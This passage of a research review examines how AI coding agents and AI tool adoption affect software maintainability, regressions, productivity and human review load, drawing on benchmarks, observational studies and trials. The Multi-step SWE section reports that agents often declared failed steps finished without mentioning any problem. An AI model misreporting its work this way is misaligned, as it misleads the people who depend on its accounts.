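| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| All earlier tests pass and next task not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

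About two thirds of the tasks began with inherited test failures, meaning tests of earlier behaviour that already failed in the starting code. Agents finished with every test passing in only 1.9% of these tasks. The scoring rule partly explains this low figure, because it required agents to repair a fault that nobody had mentioned, without seeing the test that revealed it. But it cannot explain why agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the programmers' code.

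A case from unidiff, a library for reading lists of changes between files, shows how a failure spreads. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, had to add a function that accepts the changes as text. Its code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. In the next task, it had to make another part of the library accept text. It did this correctly when it started from the programmers' version, but when it started from its own, it found the line-splitting code and copied the mistake.

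The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed all earlier tests. If agents wrote code that was harder for them to extend, they should have done worse when starting from it, even when it all worked. They did slightly better, by 2.7 points (confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1), after the researchers removed tasks that an earlier change had already completed or whose starting code they could not check. A disadvantage of more than half a point is therefore unlikely on this measure. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse from their own code (−3.8 to +1.6), so a small penalty for poor structure remains possible.

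The extra work was also small. On the 325 tasks agents solved from both starting points, they used about 3% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) when they worked from their own code, and the confidence interval included no difference.

### How far the paired result reaches

Many of the inherited failures were unfinished work. The best combination solved only 53% of the first tasks, and SWE-Maintain carried every failed attempt into the next task as if someone had accepted it. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding task. A project that reviews changes or runs tests before a merge would stop some of these attempts, so the two-thirds figure does not describe ordinary projects.

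The tasks were also small. The programmers' own solutions changed a median of 17 lines, usually in one file, and the median project had 1,744 lines of Python. An agent can read all of a project that size, which may be why the structure hardly mattered. Three tasks in a row also give the code little time to become tangled. In SlopCodeBench, the `main()` function in forge took eight checkpoints to reach its final state.

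The comparison is also limited because the tasks were divided by whether earlier tests passed. The agents' code passed mainly where the work was easier: runs that started from the programmers' code succeeded 54.3% of the time on those tasks, compared with 23.7% on tasks where the agents' code had failed. The comparison is fair because both runs in each pair faced the same task, but it provides little evidence about the code agents write when they barely manage a hard change.

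Sometimes a poor design choice caused trouble later, even though the code had passed its tests. In a project that interprets schedules for recurring jobs, an agent had to make old code run under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The project's programmer defined a replacement once for the entire file, while the agent corrected only the places that the task exercised. The agent's change passed the tests for that task and the next, but code added later relied on `xrange`, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on an unrelated task.

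Pan and colleagues looked for warning signs of such trouble among the 619 tasks with working code. None of the six properties they measured, including the size and complexity of the agent's change, predicted when the agent would fail when building on its own code but succeed when building on the programmer's. There were only 36 such failures, so the analysis could have missed a real effect. Agents were somewhat more likely to succeed only when building on their own code if their earlier change had been less complex than the programmer's, which weakly suggests that code structure matters.

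### Longer tasks and more capable models

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested newer models on much larger jobs. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours for each. One task is to write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then update it one version at a time to 5.5. Other tasks include making a cryptography library faster and upgrading a web application through successive releases of its framework.

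The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5% of its attempts, although it passed 56.8% of individual steps. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not completed by any of the nine models. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

That difference could arise because failures carry over or because some tasks are difficult from beginning to end. The researchers have not yet run each step from a correct starting point, as Pan and colleagues did, so the benchmark results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

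It does show how a fault can survive into the next step. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no problem. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, so few agents had run out of time. In a task on PDAL, a library for 3D scan data, an agent noticed that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation required 0. It accepted the result because the code from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

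Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, compared how agents handled larger changes when starting from correct code and when continuing from their own. The models dated from early 2026 or before. The study used 98 development goals from seven established projects in five languages, and each goal required changes to about 27 files on average. The score combined how much of the new behaviour worked with how much existing behaviour the agent broke. Agents scored above 80% when each goal started from the correct code and at most 38% when they continued from their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% to 21.1% on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library.

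As the work continued, the agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but they introduced regressions faster than they fixed them. With larger changes and longer sequences, the loss was far greater than the 14 points in SWE-Maintain, and it again came largely from broken behaviour.

In *SWE-CI*, a benchmark by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), one copy of a model lists what a project still lacks and another copy makes the changes, for up to 20 rounds. Most of the 20 models tested avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. The researchers prohibited the agents from running tests, so the regression rates are probably higher than in normal use.

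Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code that passed the tests with the programmers' version. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than people on Pylint's style rules, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account.

### Tangled code and broken behaviour are different debts

SlopCodeBench provides evidence that structure and success are only loosely connected. Orlanski and colleagues measured how erosion at one checkpoint correlated with results at the next, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Erosion had a correlation of −0.02 with the pass rate and 0.17 with cost. The number of lines predicted both better, at −0.21 and 0.50. A long program seems to cause agents more trouble than one whose complexity is concentrated in a few functions.

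The experiment with instructions supports the same conclusion, because agents whose code was much less eroded passed no more checkpoints. SWE-Maintain provides the most direct evidence. When the earlier features worked, agents did about as well extending their own code as extending the programmers' code. Tangled structure therefore probably does not explain most of the failures in long sequences of tasks, at least in small and medium-sized programs.

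The principal of the debt from an inherited test failure is the work of repairing the feature, and interest begins with the next task that depends on that feature. For a tangled function, the principal is the work of reorganising it. SWE-Maintain found little measurable interest on tangled code, but most of its projects were small, and poor organisation should matter most in a program too large for an agent to read in full.

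Reducing complexity does not necessarily keep old features from breaking, or vice versa. An instruction to write tidy code left old features just as likely to break, and an agent can keep every old test passing while a single function grows to 240 lines. A team that only tracks complexity or only runs the old tests will therefore miss one of the two problems. The complexity may still cause problems for people, who did none of the later maintenance in these experiments and may find a function of that length much harder to follow than an agent does.

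## How projects change after they adopt AI tools

Open-source projects that adopt AI coding tools tend to end up with more complex code and more static-analysis warnings than similar projects that don't. They often produce code faster at first, but in some groups of projects the speedup disappeared within months. These findings come from the histories of real projects, where people and tools work on the same code for many months. The projects were not randomly assigned to adopt a tool, so researchers have to estimate how each one would have developed without it.

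### Estimating the effect of adoption

A growing project collects more warnings whatever tools its programmers use, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count ordinary growth as an effect of the AI tool. Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, corrects for this with a comparison group. Suppose a project's warnings rise 56% in the six months after it adopts an AI tool, from 200 to 312. Over the same months, warnings in a similar project without the tool rise 20%, from 100 to 120. If the first project's warnings had also risen 20%, it would have 240. Its actual count is 30% higher than that, and this difference is the method's estimate of the tool's effect.

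The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups of projects would have grown at the same rate without the tool. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups grew at similar rates in the months before adoption. If their growth rates already differed, something other than the tool was causing the difference.

In a basic interrupted time series, which has no comparison group, researchers extend the trend from before the tool arrived and compare it with what happened next. If warnings rose by 10 a month before and 15 a month afterwards, the project has 90 new warnings after six months instead of 60, and the extra 30 are counted as the tool's effect. That 30 also includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a new group of contributors.

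### Cursor and autonomous agents in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used difference-in-differences to study Cursor adoption. Teams can give Cursor standing instructions in a configuration file, and the researchers dated adoption from the first commit that touched such a file. They found 806 projects with at least 10 stars that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, with a median of three contributors.

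For comparison, the researchers selected 1,380 projects that never visibly adopted Cursor. They estimated each project's likelihood of adopting it from the project's age and recent activity, then matched adopters with non-adopters that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language. Because projects adopted Cursor in different months, a late adopter could also serve as a comparison for an early one until its own adoption. Before adoption, the two groups' trends were similar enough to pass the usual statistical check.

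Three members of the same team, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, then studied autonomous agents in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026). They dated adoption from each project's first pull request by an agent, mostly between April and July 2025. They split the projects into 401 whose first visible AI tool was the agent and 117 that already used an AI code editor such as Cursor. The table shows the average change after adoption, compared with what the researchers expected without it. An asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

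| Outcome | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | +36.3%* | +3.1% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6%* | +76.6%* | −6.3% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3%* | +17.7%* | +19.0% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | +7.9% | −0.9% |
| Complexity | +41.6%* | +34.9%* | +42.9%* |

Complexity here means the whole project's total cognitive complexity, a measure related to cyclomatic complexity that gives extra weight to nested decisions.

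Lines added rose by an average of 28.6% after projects adopted Cursor, but the gain came mostly in the first two months. The average is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 58%. Commits were 55% above the expected level in the first month and 14.5% above it in the second. Lines added peaked in those two months at almost four times the expected level. After that, He and colleagues found no significant gain in speed, while warnings and complexity stayed high.

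The gain lasted longer in projects where an agent was the first AI tool. These projects added more than three times as many lines as expected in the month of adoption, and were still adding at least 49% more than expected six months later. Projects that already used an AI editor had only a brief increase. By the sixth month they were adding an estimated 61% fewer lines than expected, though this group was small.

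The complexity result for that small group is also less certain than it looks in the table. The projects' complexity was already above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request, so the agent can't have caused all of the increase. The earlier AI editor may have contributed, or the projects may have differed from their comparison group in some other way. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such differences existed before adoption and list them as a limitation.

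Both studies estimate what Cursor or an agent added to normal practice, not the effect of AI compared with no AI, because programmers in the comparison projects could use ChatGPT or Copilot without leaving a trace. A configuration file also doesn't prove that anyone kept using the tool. He and colleagues found larger increases in warnings and complexity when they looked only at projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had made at least 80% of the commits. The increases were smaller, but still present, among projects with at least ten commits a month.

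Much of the increase in warnings came from the projects having more code. In a second model that held project size constant, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. This agrees with the comparisons of individual changes, in which AI code had roughly as many warnings per line as human code. A team still has to maintain the additional code, even if each line is no worse than before.

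How a team sets up its tools may matter too. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links configuration files saved in the project, which can hold rules for the agent, to a smaller loss of quality after teams adopt agents. But a team that writes such rules may also be more careful in other ways, which would produce the same result even if the agent ignored the rules.

### Whether the added complexity slows later work

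If complexity makes a project harder to change, its programmers should add less code in the following months. He et al. tested this with a model that uses this month's complexity to predict how many lines will be added next month, taking account of the project's size, its recent pace and whether it had adopted Cursor. Speed can also affect complexity, so they used complexity from two and three months earlier to separate cause from effect. This works only if the earlier complexity affects speed solely through present complexity.

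The model uses the logarithms of both complexity and lines added, and its coefficient for complexity is −0.718. When complexity doubles, the number of lines added in the next month is therefore multiplied by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, a drop of 39%. The paper gives 64.5%, apparently because the researchers calculated 2^0.718 − 1 and reported the result as a decrease. The same correction reduces the effect of doubling the warnings from 50.3% to about 33%.

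The measured 41.6% increase in complexity after Cursor adoption would reduce lines added by about 22%, which is noticeable but too small to cancel the initial gain. To cancel it, complexity would have to more than quadruple, or warnings would have to rise to about six times their earlier level. He and colleagues therefore think that debt only partly explains why the gain faded, and that many programmers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. The gain in speed did persist in months when somebody was still editing the Cursor files. That supports their explanation, although people may edit those files mainly when a project is busy.

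The 22% is a rough estimate of how much the added complexity slows later work. In SWE-Maintain, by contrast, agents did about as well on their own working code as on code written by people. The Cursor study differs in that its projects had months to become tangled and people did much of the work. However, lines added is a crude measure of progress. A programmer who reuses an existing function adds fewer lines than one who copies it, and has usually done better work.

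### Small and large projects

*GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) used an interrupted time series to study the spread of generative AI across 1,091 open-source Python projects. In small and medium projects, code debt grew significantly faster after the tools arrived. In large projects, code debt remained stable and architectural debt fell faster than before, but design debt increased.

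Code debt roughly concerns individual lines and functions, design debt concerns how a program divides its work among functions and classes, and architectural debt concerns how its major parts depend on one another. So the large projects improved in one respect and got worse in another. They may have stricter reviews and automated checks that catch untidy lines before a merge, but a poor division of work is harder to detect this way. They may also have started a reorganisation for reasons unrelated to AI. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell these possibilities apart.

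Software Improvement Group, which sells software assessments, found in *State of Software 2026* (2026) that AI-generated code was less maintainable than human code, especially in large systems. This doesn't directly contradict Niemeyer and Wessel's more favourable finding for large systems. They followed whole projects, in which people may clean up or reject what the tools produce, while the company compared AI code with human code. The company also estimates that only 1.9% of enterprise code in production is AI-generated. If that is right, AI code could be considerably worse than the rest and still barely change the average quality of a large, old system.

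### Later changes to files that agents wrote

Measures of a whole project can't show whether the extra maintenance falls on the AI code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed individual files instead. The study sampled 508 files created by agents (Copilot, Claude, Devin and Cursor) in 100 popular projects, and 508 created by people in the same projects over the same period. It excluded Codex because Codex's commits don't identify it as the author. The researchers collected every later commit to these files until the end of January 2026, at least six months for each file.

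In the first month, files written by AI agents received about half as many commits as files written by people, and each commit changed a smaller part of the file. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, the agents' files averaged 3.0 later commits each, compared with 3.3 for the human-written files, so most of the difference arose in the early weeks.

| | Files created by agents | Files created by people |
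|---|---|---|
| Later commits | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Adding features | 21.8% | 15.1% |
| Reorganising code | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| Fixing bugs | 11.7% | 16.8% |
| Changing documentation | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| Commits made by people | 83.2% | 93.0% |

The most common reason for changing a file written by an agent was to add a feature, while for files written by people it was to fix a bug. Sawada and colleagues suggest that the agents' first versions didn't cover everything the project needed. But the same pattern would also appear if programmers used agents to start new features and then extended them as planned.

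People made 83.2% of the later commits to files that agents had created. This figure probably overstates unaided human work, since it includes AI code that wasn't credited to an AI. Even so, the agents had clearly not taken over maintaining the files they created.

The low number of bug fixes is hard to reconcile with Xia and Miller's finding that agent lines needed more repairs than human lines. Their study included lines that agents added to existing files, whereas Sawada and colleagues followed only new files and didn't adjust for each file's complexity or importance. Programmers may have kept the critical files for themselves. Sawada and colleagues also sorted the commits using an automatic classifier with a precision of about 78%, and Rahman and colleagues found that results of this kind are sensitive to the classification method.

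Sawada and colleagues also caution that a file with few changes, like a line that survives for a long time, isn't necessarily good.

### Duplication and refactoring since 2023

The largest data set on how code is changing comes from GitClear, a company that sells code measurement to development teams. With GitKraken, a maker of programming tools, it analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports the main results:

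| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplicated code, in blocks of at least five lines | +81% |
| Code that hides errors | +47% |
| Calls from new code to other functions | −35% |
| Moved code, a sign that somebody is reorganising it for reuse | −70% |
| Changes to code untouched for over a year | −74% |

Moved code began to decline before most of today's AI tools existed. According to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, an earlier study of 211 million lines found that moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10%, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that duplication had recently grown more slowly.

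These figures describe programming in general during years when AI use grew, so the trend could have other causes. GitClear's customers may have changed, companies may have started more new projects, or teams may have had less time for old code. There is no comparison group of similar teams without AI to rule these explanations out.

A falling percentage of moved code can also mislead, because it can fall even when programmers reorganise as much code as before. Suppose a team changes 100 lines a month, 20 of which are moved code. It then adopts an AI tool that writes another 100 new lines a month, while the programmers continue to move 20. The share of moved code drops from 20% to 10%. The team may still have a problem, because it now has more code to keep in order.

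The 81% increase in duplication is another reason for caution, because AI-assisted commits make up only a quarter of the total. If all commits were the same size and duplication in the other three quarters had not changed, the AI-assisted commits would need more than four times the old level of duplication to produce that increase. AI commits may well be larger, and some AI code surely goes unlabelled, but something else probably contributed.

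The Cursor and agent studies, which did have comparison groups, found no significant rise in duplication. Their scanner usually counted only blocks of at least ten statements, so it would have missed many of the shorter copies in GitClear's figures. It also measured the whole project, where older code dilutes a year's new copies. AI tools probably increase duplication, as agents did in SlopCodeBench, but the 81% doesn't measure their effect.

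GitClear's own research shows that comparing AI users with non-users can be misleading. In January 2026, GitClear found that heavy AI users produced four to ten times as much lasting code as non-users, and nine times as much code that was soon rewritten. It attributes part of the difference in output to who uses AI most. Programmers who were already very productive may have been the first to use it heavily. GitClear also has a business interest in this research, because its report offers to produce the same data for readers' own teams. The figures may still be right, but independent researchers have yet to confirm the trend at this scale.

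### Delivery speed and instability

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software workers about what happens when their code reaches production, which measures of the code in a repository don't show. It distinguishes throughput, which is how quickly and often teams deliver changes, from instability, which covers releases that fail or need unplanned repairs. RedMonk explains that the rework rate, the part of instability that covers repairs, counts unplanned releases, which are usually more common than outright failures.

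DORA's 2024 survey linked a 25-point increase in AI adoption to a 1.5% drop in throughput and a 7.2% drop in stability, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. Its 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents (Faros AI, *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*), linked AI use to higher throughput but still to greater instability (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this result was to be expected with a maturing technology, because teams under pressure to move faster tend to put stability second.

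DORA's newest report, from May 2026, covers the return on investment from AI. DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026) describes its main pattern as a J-curve, in which productivity dips for one to three months after adoption and then climbs. In the report's model, the change failure rate (the share of releases that cause a failure) rises from 5% to 6% after adoption, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). A team that makes 100 releases a month would go from five failures to six, or to about seven if it also released 20% more often.

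The J-curve is almost the reverse of the pattern He and colleagues found, in which speed jumped at once and then fell back. The two may differ partly because they measure different things. A programmer with a new tool can add thousands of lines in the first week, but a company gets no benefit until it has reviewed, tested and released them. Companies also tend to keep using a tool they have paid for, while volunteers can drop it.

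DORA's evidence has the same weakness as GitClear's, since teams that adopt AI eagerly may also release more hastily for other reasons. Its surveys also depend on what people recall and report about their own teams. But the link between AI adoption and instability has appeared in successive years, even as the link with throughput reversed, so the instability finding is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one survey.

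### How much faster programmers work

A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

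That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have improved greatly since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025, covering 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why its results are unreliable. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

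METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, so the trial lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

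METR (2026) has since surveyed 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026. The typical respondent thought AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The two can differ because people can use AI to finish many extra tasks that weren't worth much. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of added value. METR (2026) also analyzed seven staff members' Claude Code sessions and estimated a time-savings factor of 1.5 to 13, which it considers a loose upper limit.

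The newest estimate comes from a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which gave participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the result shows how much the tools have improved rather than how much time they save compared with working without them.

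All of these METR estimates cover only the task at hand. A programmer who finished a task in half the time would count as a success even if others needed an extra day to understand a function in the resulting code. Some participants in the second trial said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they used AI.

A project doesn't necessarily speed up when its programmers work faster. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used difference-in-differences on records from 718 companies, including coding activity, task lists and calendars. Both AI assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but only part of the gain reached the companies' software output. With agents, the rest was held up in code review, which took longer and led to more requests for changes.

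## Why human review becomes the bottleneck

With AI tools, a programmer can propose many more changes, but someone still has to decide whether each one belongs in the project. The number of people who can make that decision grows slowly, because they have to know the project well. When more changes arrive than reviewers can handle, a team can let them wait, read them less carefully, or merge some without human review. Company records show all three. There is good evidence that reviewers have more work, but it is much less clear whether lighter review has let more faults through, mainly because the usual measures would miss many of them.

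### How a small increase causes a long wait

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average number of days from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

which gives 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half a day. If an AI tool lets the team's programmers submit 20% more changes, 9.6 arrive each day and the average becomes 1 ÷ (10 − 9.6), or 2.5 days. The reviewers work as fast as before, yet a change takes five times as long to get through. The average number of changes waiting or under review rises from 4 to 24.

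The jump happens because the team has less spare capacity. If five extra changes arrive on a busy Monday, a team that can review two more changes a day than it usually receives catches up in two and a half days. A team that can review only 0.4 more a day needs twelve and a half days, and another busy day will probably come before then. If 10 or more changes arrive each day, the backlog grows without limit.

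The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary at random (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that all changes wait in one queue. It also assumes that reviewers never hurry or skip anything, which real reviewers do when the queue gets long. The formula therefore helps explain why waits can grow so suddenly, but it isn't useful for predicting how long a particular team's changes will take.

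Review capacity can also shrink if AI-generated changes are longer than human ones, as they were at Google. If longer changes cut the example team's capacity from 10 reviews a day to 9, each change takes a full day to get through review instead of half a day, even if only the original 8 changes arrive each day.

*Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial-technology start-up, reports that the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the company required approval from a second account. The rule may account for only part of the increase, because merges also rose from 45.4 to 128.8 a week and the company changed how it tested and merged code in the same period. Review did catch some faults. On one pull request built by an agent, an engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine, although the automated run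 had passed.

### How much of the extra code is released

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra output makes it from writing to release. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of Copilot use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected. The table shows how much weekly output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

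| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The study's best-known figures are 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. They come from adding up the three columns, so they combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025. The researchers did not observe a group of developers whose commits rose by 180%. The sum for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, because these cannot publish a release themselves. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 145%, which is fairer to compare with the 30% increase in releases but still much larger.

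Developers often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which could inflate all of these numbers. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. Docker may itself make people more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. The effect of interactive agents on commits is well above 23%, but their effect on releases is not, so the same check matters more for releases. The researchers report that the non-AI tools had much smaller effects than the AI tools at every stage.

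The gap between commits and releases doesn't by itself show that review holds the code back. The study did not measure how long reviews took, and the steepest drop, between lines and files, comes before any review. Wordy code probably explains some of that drop. Counting releases also misses growth in their contents. A project that publishes a new version every month could put twice as many features into each one and still show no increase.

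App store data give another reason for caution about where the bottleneck lies, because faster review would not have brought users to the many new apps that received few ratings. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

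Demirer and Musolff, two of the three researchers, are paid research consultants for Microsoft, according to the disclosure accompanying Demirer and colleagues' paper. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot. The paper's main finding, that large gains in coding shrink before release, runs against Microsoft's interest in selling Copilot.

### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by treating software production as a chain. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as assembling commits into a pull request or reviewing it. If neither input can easily replace the other, the stage with the least capacity limits the whole chain.

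In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, a stage needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a jar needs one lid and a second is useless. Above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate 0.25, so extra code is worth little without extra human effort.

Let G be the output of one stage relative to its level before the tool arrived, so that G = 2 means twice as much. If human effort at the next stage stays the same, the model gives the next stage's relative output as

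next G = (0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The 0.75 is the estimated weight of the previous stage's output, so a 1% increase there initially raises output at the next stage by 0.75%. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so the calculation starts from G = 3.28, and each result goes into the formula for the following stage:

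| Stage | Increase in the model | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The model also implies that a better autocomplete tool would barely increase releases further. Even if a tool produced unlimited code, which would reduce G⁻³ to zero, the next stage would grow by only 59% and releases by about 9%, practically the same as with today's autocomplete.

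That is a strong conclusion from a small amount of evidence. Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to fit five measurements from one tool, and assumed both numbers are the same at every stage. People who save time on writing can spend some of it on reviewing, but the calculation doesn't allow for that. The researchers call the model highly stylised and don't claim to have identified the true relationship.

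With the same two numbers, the model predicts only about a third of the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests for interactive agents, because these tools also help with later stages. Autonomous agents open pull requests themselves, and their effect on pull requests was about twice their effect on commits. As tools take over one stage, the shortage of human effort moves to the next, which after a pull request is usually review.

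Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, described the same shift in June 2026. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fung said that writing code and tests rarely slowed the team any more, but verification, code review and security now slowed it. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer advises managers to make teams smaller and move people toward merging, releasing and maintaining software. The queue example supports moving people to this work. If reviewing capacity also rises 20%, from 10 changes a day to 12, then with 9.6 changes arriving a day, a change takes slightly less than the original half day to get through review.

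### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Three of the researchers had also worked on the Cursor study.

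Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company reached its goal in the tenth month. Using difference-in-differences, the researchers estimate that individual AI use increased pull requests by a factor of roughly 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and some of it may also have been due to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

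For the reviewers, this meant more pull requests, and longer ones. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company dealt with this partly by using automated reviewers and partly by having people say less:

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
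| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Because people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, the number each reviewer handled probably rose by a factor of about 1.6 rather than 2. Nearly all of that increase went into silent approvals, which roughly doubled, while the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. A reviewer may approve a good change silently after reading it closely and finding nothing to add. But if people were reading the extra changes as carefully as before, the number of comments would probably have grown at least a little.

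Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same person's other pull requests that month, after adjustment for size. This suggests that reviewers found the AI changes harder to judge or left them until later. The AI pull requests received 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so people may have had more questions about them. He et al. see the delay as work piling up in front of a fixed number of reviewers, but a general backlog should delay all of a person's pull requests alike.

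### What a steady revert rate leaves out

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly during the study. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-authored pull requests merged. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse. The evidence supports that much, because the company would have had to undo more of the new code if it had regularly broken the product in obvious ways.

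Failures can increase even when the failure rate stays the same. If a company merges 1,000 changes and reverts 20, then later merges 3,100 and reverts 62, its revert rate is 2% both times, but its customers face about three times as many mistakes the second time. At the company studied, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times by the end while pull requests had grown 1.8 times, so reverts increased in number but fell as a share of pull requests.

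The revert rate also counts only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Teams often fix a small fault with another change instead, particularly once other work depends on the faulty code. Undiscovered security holes and tangled functions that work don't lead to reverts either. Lighter review could even lower the revert rate for a while if people take longer to discover mistakes.

Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times while those for new features grew 2.1 times, which gives some reason for concern. The researchers had no access to the company's task lists, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing new AI code or old faults they finally had time for. Two weeks is also a short time for problems to appear, whereas Xia and Miller counted repairs over 180 days.

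The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He et al. describe as essentially flat. But the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%, and with 3.1 times as many pull requests overall, about five times as many went unmerged. Some of these may have been opened too recently to be merged before the data ended.

The company had unusually favourable conditions, with generous budgets and many new projects. Data from one company can't establish what happens at others, so a broader data set is more useful for that.

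### The study behind the October headlines

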